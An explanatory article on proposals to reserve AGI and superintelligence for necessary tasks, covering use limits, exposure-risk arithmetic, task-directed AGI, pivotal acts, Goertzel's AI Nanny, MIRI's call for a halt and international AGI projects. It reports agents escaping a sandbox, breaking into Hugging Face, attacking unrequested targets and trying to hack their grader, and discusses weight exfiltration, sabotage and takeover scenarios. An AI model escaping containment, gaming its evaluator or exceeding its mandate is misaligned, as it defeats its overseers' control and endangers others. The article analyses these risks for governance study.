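# Reserving AGI and superintelligence for necessary tasks: the proposals and whether they could work

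## What it means to reserve powerful AI for necessary tasks

Reserving powerful AI for necessary tasks means using the most capable AI systems only where the need is great and nothing safer will do, and leaving other work to weaker systems or to people. Someone who holds this view might allow such a system to be used to search for a vaccine during an outbreak, but not to improve a company's advertising copy. The view lies between the more familiar positions that companies should build and sell ever more capable AI under ordinary product safeguards and that nobody should build it. It appears in research proposals and draft laws, and in 2026 AI companies began to apply parts of it to their own models.

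### The systems in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as a skilled human, though usage varies a little. MIRI, a research institute that expects smarter-than-human AI to end in catastrophe, writes in *The Problem* (2024) that the leading companies aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, which is a higher bar.

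Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive domains. In a 2026 article for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, adds that superintelligent systems would be fully autonomous and could overpower a country's security institutions. If superintelligence is autonomous by definition, nobody can reserve it for particular tasks, because it would choose its own. A proposal to reserve it therefore assumes that a system can be far more capable than people and still work only on what they give it. Some critics think the question is premature. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible.

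A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A rule on frontier models therefore covers different systems every few months, and it can stop covering a model even though that model is no safer than before.

By late 2026 frontier models do some things that no human had managed, but they still fail at much ordinary office work. In the autumn Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified, while the commentator Zvi, in *AI #196*, treated it as settled by Thanksgiving and reported that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from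 the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 15.8% of freelance projects well enough for a paying client, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test came out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour AI research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. None of this amounts to AGI as defined above, but the gap is narrowing, and it is wider for some tasks than for others.

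### Limits on use, access and capability

A use limit is a rule on the purposes for which people may use an existing system. Anthropic adopted one in November 2026. The company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. During the wait, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work.

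An access limit is a rule on who may use a system. Anthropic set one in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

A capability limit restricts how capable a system may be made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislating one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on his plan, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei offers no values.

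The proposal to reserve AI for necessary tasks is a use limit, which is hard to enforce because someone has to see what each user is doing and judge why. An access limit is a rough substitute. Checking who people are is easier than checking what they intend, but an approved user can still do unapproved things. A capability limit avoids both problems, but it also rules out every use that needs capabilities above the limit, even a necessary one such as developing a vaccine.

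A pause differs from all three because it stops an activity for a time, whatever the purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026. When a pause ends, people can again use the system for anything. A ban has no end date and makes no exception for worthy purposes. In Persuasion, Miotti calls for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, arguing that no technical solution is in sight that would keep people in control of it. This is close to a capability limit, except that Amodei's threshold would let a model through once safety had caught up.

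People hold these positions in different combinations. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress quoted by Common Dreams, wants a pause on advanced AI development and a separate ban on superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, but his company restricts what its newest models may do.

### What makes a task necessary

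The tasks that come up most often are medicine, disaster relief, preventing pandemics, cyber defence and AI safety research. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) urges developers to stop racing toward self-improvement and work on disease. A reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, covers pandemics and disasters: a universal vaccine, protection against asteroid strikes and runaway climate change, and help against mass starvation if supply chains or electrical grids collapse. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own 14-day rule.

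Few of these writers want a closed list of permitted tasks, and the tasks they list are better read as examples of what people would be sorry to lose. The reply to Miotti argues against banning the technology. The Townhall piece calls for companies to devote at least 75% of their computing power to "businesses, researchers, and ordinary Americans", which would cover advertising copy as well as cancer research.

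A necessity test has two parts. The task must serve an important purpose, and there must be no safer way to achieve it. The first condition is not enough by itself because almost any work can claim an important purpose. A laboratory that designs a drug, a hospital that drafts discharge letters and a firm that sells billing software to the hospital can all say that they work in medicine, but they differ in whether something safer would do the job. An older model can probably draft the letters. If it can, using a frontier system adds risk and gains little, however important the hospital is. The second condition is not enough by itself either, since a video game that only a superintelligence could design has no safer substitute, but nobody needs it. Some laws on hazardous substances already have this two-part structure.

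The second part is harder to apply than it first appears. A task may pass during an outbreak, when a safer method would arrive too late, and fail a year later. The system also has to be able to do the task, which can't be assumed even for safety research, the favoured exemption. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, a common task in safety research, and its staff judged none of the results useful. On that evidence, the exemption is easier to defend for supporting work such as coding and monitoring than for deciding what to study.

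Another difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same capability can serve both protective and harmful purposes. The reply in Persuasion argues against banning such systems because an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help develop the vaccine against it. That overlap is also a reason to doubt that anyone can tell the purpose of the work by examining it. Anthropic's rule has the same problem. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the exemption depends on the line between capabilities work and safety work, which the company draws for itself. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a two-part test does little if the party that wants to use the system also decides whether the test is met.

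### The argument from exposure

The case for using a dangerous system rarely rests on simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that one use ends in a severe failure, and N the number of uses. If the uses are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one severe failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, the total risk is about 1% over ten uses and about 63% over a thousand. While the total risk is small, it stays close to N times p, so cutting the number of uses a hundredfold reduces it about as much as making each use a hundred times safer. Cutting the number of uses may well be easier. To keep the total risk under 1% over a thousand uses, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per use, and would have to establish that the rate was that low before starting.

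The 0.1% is only an illustration, and nobody has a credible measurement of p for AGI. It also probably varies by task. The uses that a necessity test would exclude first, such as advertising copy, are probably among the safest, while work on pathogens or on defending networks puts the system close to the means of doing harm. If ten reserved tasks each carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be about 40%, far higher than for a hundred uses at 0.1% each.

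Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The formula still holds for any p, but if developers can lower p, safer uses are an alternative to fewer uses, and a developer who could make p low enough would have little reason to ration. He and people like Miotti disagree about how far anyone can lower p and how an outsider would know.

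The assumption that failures are independent is less plausible, because every copy of a model shares the same training and the same flaws. The table compares three cases, each with an average failure chance of 0.1% per use. In the first, failures are independent. In the second, there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that gives each use a 1% chance of failing, and without the flaw it never fails. In the third, there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every use fail.

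| Number of uses | Independent failures | Possible hidden flaw | Flaw that shows at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |

If flaws are shared, the chance that anything goes wrong over many uses is lower than 63%, but failures happen together. In the third case, a thousand uses are no more likely to produce a failure than one, but a failure would occur in all thousand. Restricting use would then limit the damage without changing the probability of failure.

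There is little evidence on how strongly failures correlate across models. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, which reports the data vendor's own test, found that when two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. The errors were misreadings of company policies, which are far less serious than catastrophic failures, but they suggest that spreading work across rival models would not make the models' failures independent.

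The arithmetic also gives little reason to ration use when p is large. If each use has a 50% chance of failure, ten uses make failure almost certain, so cutting the number from a thousand to ten achieves almost nothing. MIRI takes roughly this view of smarter-than-human AI. Its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade, whatever it is first used for. The exposure argument fits systems that are only occasionally dangerous. These include current frontier models, perhaps AGI, and superintelligence only if the pessimists are wrong.

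It is also unclear what counts as a use, since AI can cause harm before a developer releases it. The post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that agents inside a company could sabotage research or copy their own parameters off its hardware, even during training, and that tests done just before release would not catch this.

In July 2026, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no connection to the outside world, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes Amodei as saying that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei runs a competitor, but he added that such incidents had happened across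 the industry, including at his own company. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

No customer's request set off the break-in, so limiting customers' requests would not have prevented it. N has to include training runs, tests and a company's own daily use, which are substantial. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, unreleased models account for much of a speed-up at Anthropic that METR measured at about 1.9 times the company's earlier rate of progress. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted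 most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A developer that reserved a model for ten necessary tasks would also have to test it first, perhaps thousands of times, and each test would also be an exposure.

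## Task-directed AGI and the idea of one decisive use

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took seriously the possibility that people could risk only one exposure. In the mid-2010s, mostly on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, he described an AGI that would do a job large enough to keep anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI, and would then stop. The idea shaped MIRI's thinking for years, until the institute turned to campaigning for an international halt.

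### Goals that can be finished

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the word "genie" for this kind of AI and "sovereign" for one that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. If someone asks a genie to paint cars pink, it does so and leaves that person to judge whether the order was a good idea, whereas a sovereign might decide by itself what the world should do about cars.

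Telling a machine to do one thing doesn't make its goal bounded, as Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows with a scene from a Disney film. Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it goes on pouring until it has flooded the workshop. Suppose the broomstick has until 1pm and scores each outcome o like this:

U(o) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise

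The goal concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline, and no outcome scores above 1. But the broomstick maximises its expected score, which here is the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt. Say that it is 99.9% sure after the last bucket it needed and would be 99.95% sure after one more. Nothing in U counts the cost of water or effort, so it fetches another bucket. The same reasoning applies to every bucket after that. If E[U | π] is the expected score of a plan π, there is an endless series of plans, each more laborious than the last and each slightly better:

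E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

A broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 can fill the cauldron and stop. This is much closer to a bounded task, but a plan that floods the workshop would also be acceptable, and the broomstick could still destroy the world afterwards without breaking the rule. Yudkowsky therefore wanted two further properties. "Mild optimization" means that an AGI told to paint one car pink does so without pursuing a perfect score so hard that it fills the universe with pink cars. "Low impact" means that it does the job with as few side effects as it can. He listed both as open research problems, and warned that a crude penalty on side effects might lead a system to rearrange the universe to minimize its own measured impact.

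The processes inside the system have to be bounded too. A subroutine that tries to save memory "as far as possible" has an open-ended goal even if the overall system does not. So even if a developer gives an AGI only one necessary job, what the system does to carry it out could still be open-ended.

### Limited jobs and limited powers

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean before and during a job. Its designers have to describe only one result, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and can leave out most other human values. A limited job may also need only limited powers, so developers could try to hold the system at the level the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. On Arbital, the hoped-for gain is a reduction in difficulty from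 "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

An AI could be limited in several ways. An oracle would only answer questions. A "known-algorithm" AI would hardly modify itself, so its designers would still understand most of how it works. A "behaviorist genie" would know a great deal about materials and machines but would not model human minds in any detail, which would presumably make it worse at manipulating people.

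In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky says this approach is safer because designers can avoid running a dangerous search for plans, instead of having to make sure the search returns a good answer. He also names two obstacles, and both look at least as serious now as when he wrote.

One is that gaining power helps with almost any task. A broomstick with more cameras, a larger water supply and control over anyone who might empty the cauldron is more likely to succeed, so the pressure to acquire such things arises throughout the system, and designers would have to counter it everywhere. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test are a small example of the tendency he described, though one incident doesn't show that it is universal.

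The other obstacle is that narrow abilities can often be derived from general ones. An AGI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers can't set its ability at each separately. For the same reason, Yudkowsky was sceptical of proposals to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", since it may contain no such part. Large language models fit this description fairly well. One training run produces skill at translation, programming and chemistry together, and developers can't simply choose a different level for each. If a necessary job calls for general reasoning, the system that does it will probably also be able to do many unnecessary and dangerous things.

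Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the genie design made AI much safer. In an exchange with Yudkowsky below the Arbital article, he objected that a genie needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. If those decisions require advice from AI systems that also need human decisions, the human effort can grow exponentially. He preferred a system that consults a person occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say. He thought its errors would mostly be harmless, because it doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values to predict that users won't give instructions that lead to their own deaths.

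Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of burrito-making AI on society, and that making the burrito was probably much easier. He also suspected that a powerful system built to win approval would find proposals that its user would approve by mistake. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case confining it to bounded jobs would help very little. Neither man had experimental evidence. Christiano's point about human effort seems strong against a genie in daily use but much weaker against one that does a single job.

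In this scheme, the operators choose the task, and no outsider checks them. Arbital calls moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AGI. Its users face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during construction.

### The least dangerous job that is still enough

In the exposure formula, a single use makes N equal to 1, and the total risk is p plus whatever training and testing add. Cutting the number of uses can't lower the risk any further, so the remaining choice is which job to give the AGI.

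An entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, describes the minimality principle, which holds that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps later AGIs from destroying the world soon afterwards. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires of the AGI, so a plan with alarming physical actions may be less dangerous than one that looks gentle. Destroying computer chips, for example, might take less dangerous thinking than persuading every government to regulate them, because persuasion requires understanding human minds in detail.

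The principle of necessity can also apply to the system's own reasoning. It may be dangerous for an AGI to search every possible domain for strategies to reach a goal, but such a search may sometimes be necessary. Designers could therefore confine routine work to searches within one domain, require permission for each wider search, and have operators check the results before the work continues.

Yudkowsky called this job a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using it for events that secure a win or make one much more likely. In practice it usually means a single action, done with AI, that ends the period in which others could cause a catastrophe with AI. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context and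 never read the definition, which makes many arguments about it hard to follow.

Yudkowsky wanted a strict definition of "pivotal" because people can argue that almost anything has some relevance to the future of humanity. Arbital's article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones. Dealing more low cards doesn't help, because the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card stops the game. Most of the tasks that people now call necessary don't meet this standard. The article lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among events that are not pivotal.

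The job can't be trivial, then. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe, and so is Google Maps, but nobody can prevent a catastrophe with either. The article's more serious example is an AI sealed in so that it can only produce proofs of mathematical statements chosen in advance. Another machine checks the proofs and then discards them, so people learn only that the statements are provable. Such a system might be safe even if it were hostile, but Yudkowsky knew of no set of theorems whose provability would save the world. He added that MIRI would make the design a high priority if somebody found a world-saving use for it.

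The job also should not need a fully general system with a complete account of human values, since that brings back the problem of building a sovereign. But most interesting jobs require general abilities, and specifying the jobs safely can require an arbitrarily complicated description of what people want.

One candidate in between is to have a behaviorist genie build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Fifty researchers copied this way and run 10,000 times faster than normal would each do about 27 years of thinking in a day. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would have a large advantage over everyone else in the race. Other candidates on the list, which would also take major engineering, are greatly increasing human intelligence and directly preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

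In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky later argued that there is no "weak" pivotal act. Such an act would have to be powerful enough to stop every other AGI, yet possible for an AI too weak to be dangerous, and people would have to be unable to do it already without AI. He sees no reason why anything should meet all three conditions. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes this passage at length. Yudkowsky's stock example of an act that would be strong enough is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't ask for perfection from the AGI that does such a thing, but he writes that with current techniques even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" is too much to expect.

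The argument is persuasive about engineering, but less so about politics. Governments could restrict AI chips without any superhuman technology if enough of them agreed to, but they have not. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that people can't solve the problem now because other actors of similar strength oppose them. Whether an AGI is needed therefore depends on a judgement about what governments will do. Arbital's own list includes, as a borderline case, a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies.

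### Goertzel's AI Nanny and Wei Dai's success stories

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an AGI that would guard humanity for generations. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes it as connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Meanwhile, people would work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which AI surpasses and transforms humanity. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

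Goertzel bases his case for an AI nanny on the claims that nobody can halt technological progress, that this progress lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely remake the world, because the nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. He calls it only mildly superhuman, but he also says it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which could well count as superintelligence.

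The nanny has a deadline, but it hardly has a task by Yudkowsky's definition, because abolishing disease and guarding against every threatening technology can each absorb any amount of effort. The wiki article *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in a fully friendly AI. One of Goertzel's safeguards supports their objection. The nanny must not take actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, so it would have to predict humanity's opinion of everything it did.

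Goertzel concedes that specifying the nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He worries less that it would seek power beyond its mandate, because he thinks the arguments for that tendency apply to systems that compete with rivals of similar strength, and the nanny would have none. But in the cauldron example, the broomstick has no rivals either, and it still floods the workshop because it can never be quite certain that it has finished.

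Either a single party would have to install a nanny without anyone's permission, or powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do today. Goertzel finds both conceivable. But governments that could cooperate that closely might not need the nanny.

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, made this trade-off between technical and political difficulty easier to see by collecting the "success stories" that safety researchers seemed to have in mind when they chose what to work on. One of them, the pivotal tool, is essentially Yudkowsky's plan, in which an oracle or task-directed AGI performs one limited but decisive act and then waits for further instructions. In another, the interim quality-of-life improver, the major powers agree to limit the development or deployment of advanced AI, which gives researchers time to learn how to build a very capable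 system safely. Meanwhile, people use relatively safe and limited AI, not necessarily the best available, to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems.

Wei Dai rated the technical difficulty of the pivotal tool as medium and that of the quality-of-life improver as low. The pivotal tool needs a large lead over competing AI and highly reliable people in control of it, but not strong international coordination. The quality-of-life improver needs no lead, because it assumes that coordination has already dealt with the competition. These are one person's estimates, and he invited readers to dispute them. The two stories also treat necessary tasks very differently. Medicine is the main use of the quality-of-life improver but would be no reason to switch on a pivotal tool. The quality-of-life improver is also closer to what most people now mean by reserving AI for necessary work, except that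 the most powerful systems are held back altogether and weaker ones do the necessary work.

### Critch's objections and the replies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a group planning a pivotal act can do harm long before it has an AGI. He has in mind plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, through hacking, physical sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats. Such a group would have to recruit people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would distrust it, and its members would come to distrust each other. Once the group had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before competitors could respond. Because staff change jobs and talk, rival companies would learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more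 risks.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project would probably do so eventually if the world let such projects continue. He denies that the first company with a safe AGI must therefore stop the others itself. He argues that long before then, a company will have surprising capabilities it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He even supports developing the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, as long as AGI developers aren't the ones planning to build them. Amodei's call for regulators to set capability thresholds is roughly the kind of step Critch had in mind, though Amodei runs one of the companies in the race.

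In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many institutions each bring about part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. He thinks the process would be safer and probably more practical.

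Yudkowsky replied beneath the article that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic any such plan is. Other readers pointed out that nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI. A detector that is quick to act will shut down harmless machines, one that is slow to act will miss real threats, and one that receives constant updates gives attackers more ways in.

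This reply seriously weakens the immune system example, since sharing enforcement among several states doesn't make it any gentler. It weakens the rest of Critch's case less, because states, unlike a company with a secret plan, can at least make rules for their own territory and be held accountable for them. The reply also doesn't address the fear and racing that the plan would cause.

Another commenter defended pivotal acts by distinguishing between avoiding causing harm and reducing harm overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked tests, which reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt someone but led to much more harm from the disease. Similarly, a cautious project that gives up on pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but somebody else's AGI may still cause one. Extra steps and participants could slow down the most careful developers in particular.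 The commenter also thought pivotal acts needn't be so destructive. Fast-running copies of the best human thinkers might be able to track AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is if nobody acts decisively. Someone who expects the first careless AGI to destroy the world within a few years will accept a good deal of distrust and racing, while those who think many smaller changes could together make the world safe will see the plan as a large and avoidable risk. One reader of Critch's first article suggested treating the choice as a matter of degree, in which a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. That seems better than framing it as a choice between acts and processes.

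### Why MIRI turned to an international halt

By the late 2010s, at least, MIRI was not planning to perform the act itself. In 2017 it published an outline in which developers build a "minimal aligned AGI", and some readers took this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the outline described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI's own work was meant to help whoever built AGI choose a design they could align. In 2020 MIRI acknowledged that the research programme it had begun in 2017 as part of this work had largely failed.

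MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change early the next year. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. Its new objective, Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

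These reasons differ from Critch's, since MIRI did not say that planning a pivotal act was wrong or that it frightened other developers. But a pivotal act needs an AGI that is very powerful and aligned well enough to use once. If nobody can align such a system in time, there is no usable system to reserve. Limiting an unaligned AGI to one task doesn't help if that one use is likely to be fatal.

MIRI kept the aim of stopping every other developer, but it now wants governments to do this by agreement, before anyone has a dangerous system. It has since drafted a treaty for the purpose. While a halt lasts, the world would forgo any cure that only a smarter AI could find. By the standard of the pivotal act, this is a smaller concession than it sounds, because curing cancer was never a good enough reason to run such a system.

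## One international project with sole rights to advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a halt of the kind MIRI wants, with one exception. Governments would stop everyone from developing advanced AI except a single laboratory, which they would support jointly. The paper was published three years before Miotti called in Persuasion for a prohibition on superintelligence. Unlike a pivotal act, which depends on one group building an AGI before its rivals, MAGIC would stop the rivals first, so that the people building the AGI could take their time.

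### A monopoly inside a moratorium

Under the proposal, MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective. Exclusivity means that no other organisation could lawfully train a model with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs, and would later restrict the sale of advanced chips. The paper argues that testing finished models is not enough, because a model may become dangerous during training and somebody must be able to stop the run.

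A compute threshold limits capability only indirectly. It applies regardless of purpose, so it would stop a very large medical model but permit a small one that helped design pathogens. It also weakens as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time to compensate, so work that was legal one year could be illegal the next. They expected narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection to continue as before, and argued that people can largely control models below the limit because they act under supervision. That argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, when companies run agents on tasks that take a person hours. A cap on new training runs also does not settle what happens to the powerful models that companies have already trained.

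MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, among the most capable when the paper appeared, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would slowly make more capable models if they succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if they failed. The authors admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs and that progress could be slow, so the laboratory might do little for years. They describe no exception for emergencies, so if a pandemic began in the meantime, MAGIC could offer only what its staff had already judged safe.

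The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison if they disclosed secrets. The proposal suggests Singapore as a neutral site. MAGIC would also vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, because a method that makes a small, safe model more capable might do the same for the largest and least understood ones.

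Any country could join the moratorium and share in the benefits, but only a select group would take part in the most advanced research. At first, the public would receive scientific results but no access to a general model. MAGIC would begin with narrow AI for particular problems, such as a cure for cancer, check that the results posed no danger, and pass them to every member at almost no cost. It would then move on to general-purpose AI only if its systems were "deemed to be sufficiently safe". Member states could use that AI to automate a large part of their economies.

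This sequence partly satisfies the necessity test, since MAGIC would try narrow tools before general ones. But the restriction is temporary. Once someone judges the general systems safe, member states could use them freely, for writing advertising copy as well as developing vaccines.

### Who would choose the tasks

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would decide how the general systems are used, and they give no voting rule or list of permitted uses. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), would let innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. The two groups could easily disagree, most likely when a government urgently wants a system that the experts are not satisfied with.

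In 2024 ControlAI, Miotti's non-profit, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan with a longer timetable. In its first phase, countries would adopt laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would develop the foundations for "transformative AI under human control". The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. It makes no exception for urgent tasks during the first 20 years, so it postpones the question of what a superintelligence should be used for.

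Readers of *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong argued mostly about what it would forbid. One thought a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would be either too unpopular to enforce or too weak to matter. A defender of the plan replied that the ban covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software written by people. The critic answered that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. That seems correct, and makes the ban much broader than the defender suggested. Another reader proposed that GUARD raise money by selling shares and subscriptions. This might win over the industry, but it would also give GUARD a reason to find as many uses for its models as it could.

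*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the most specific answer on who decides. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar take as their model Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system. Other writers had looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, and much less for war or science. Their project therefore assumes wide use, which differs from reserving AGI for necessary tasks.

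MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents the draft as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, and would have to show that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

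The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that comply with the rules, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and no coalition could outvote it on any decision.

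Major decisions need more support, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run it), and what constraints to build into its values. Forethought's main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need five partners. Its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States might not need any partners. If companies bought all 23% of the equity on offer, at most 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States' 52% of the equity would then give it at least 67.5% of the votes, unless the treaty fixed its voting share at 52%. The founders' separate consent therefore protects the smaller countries, but the draft treaty doesn't require it.

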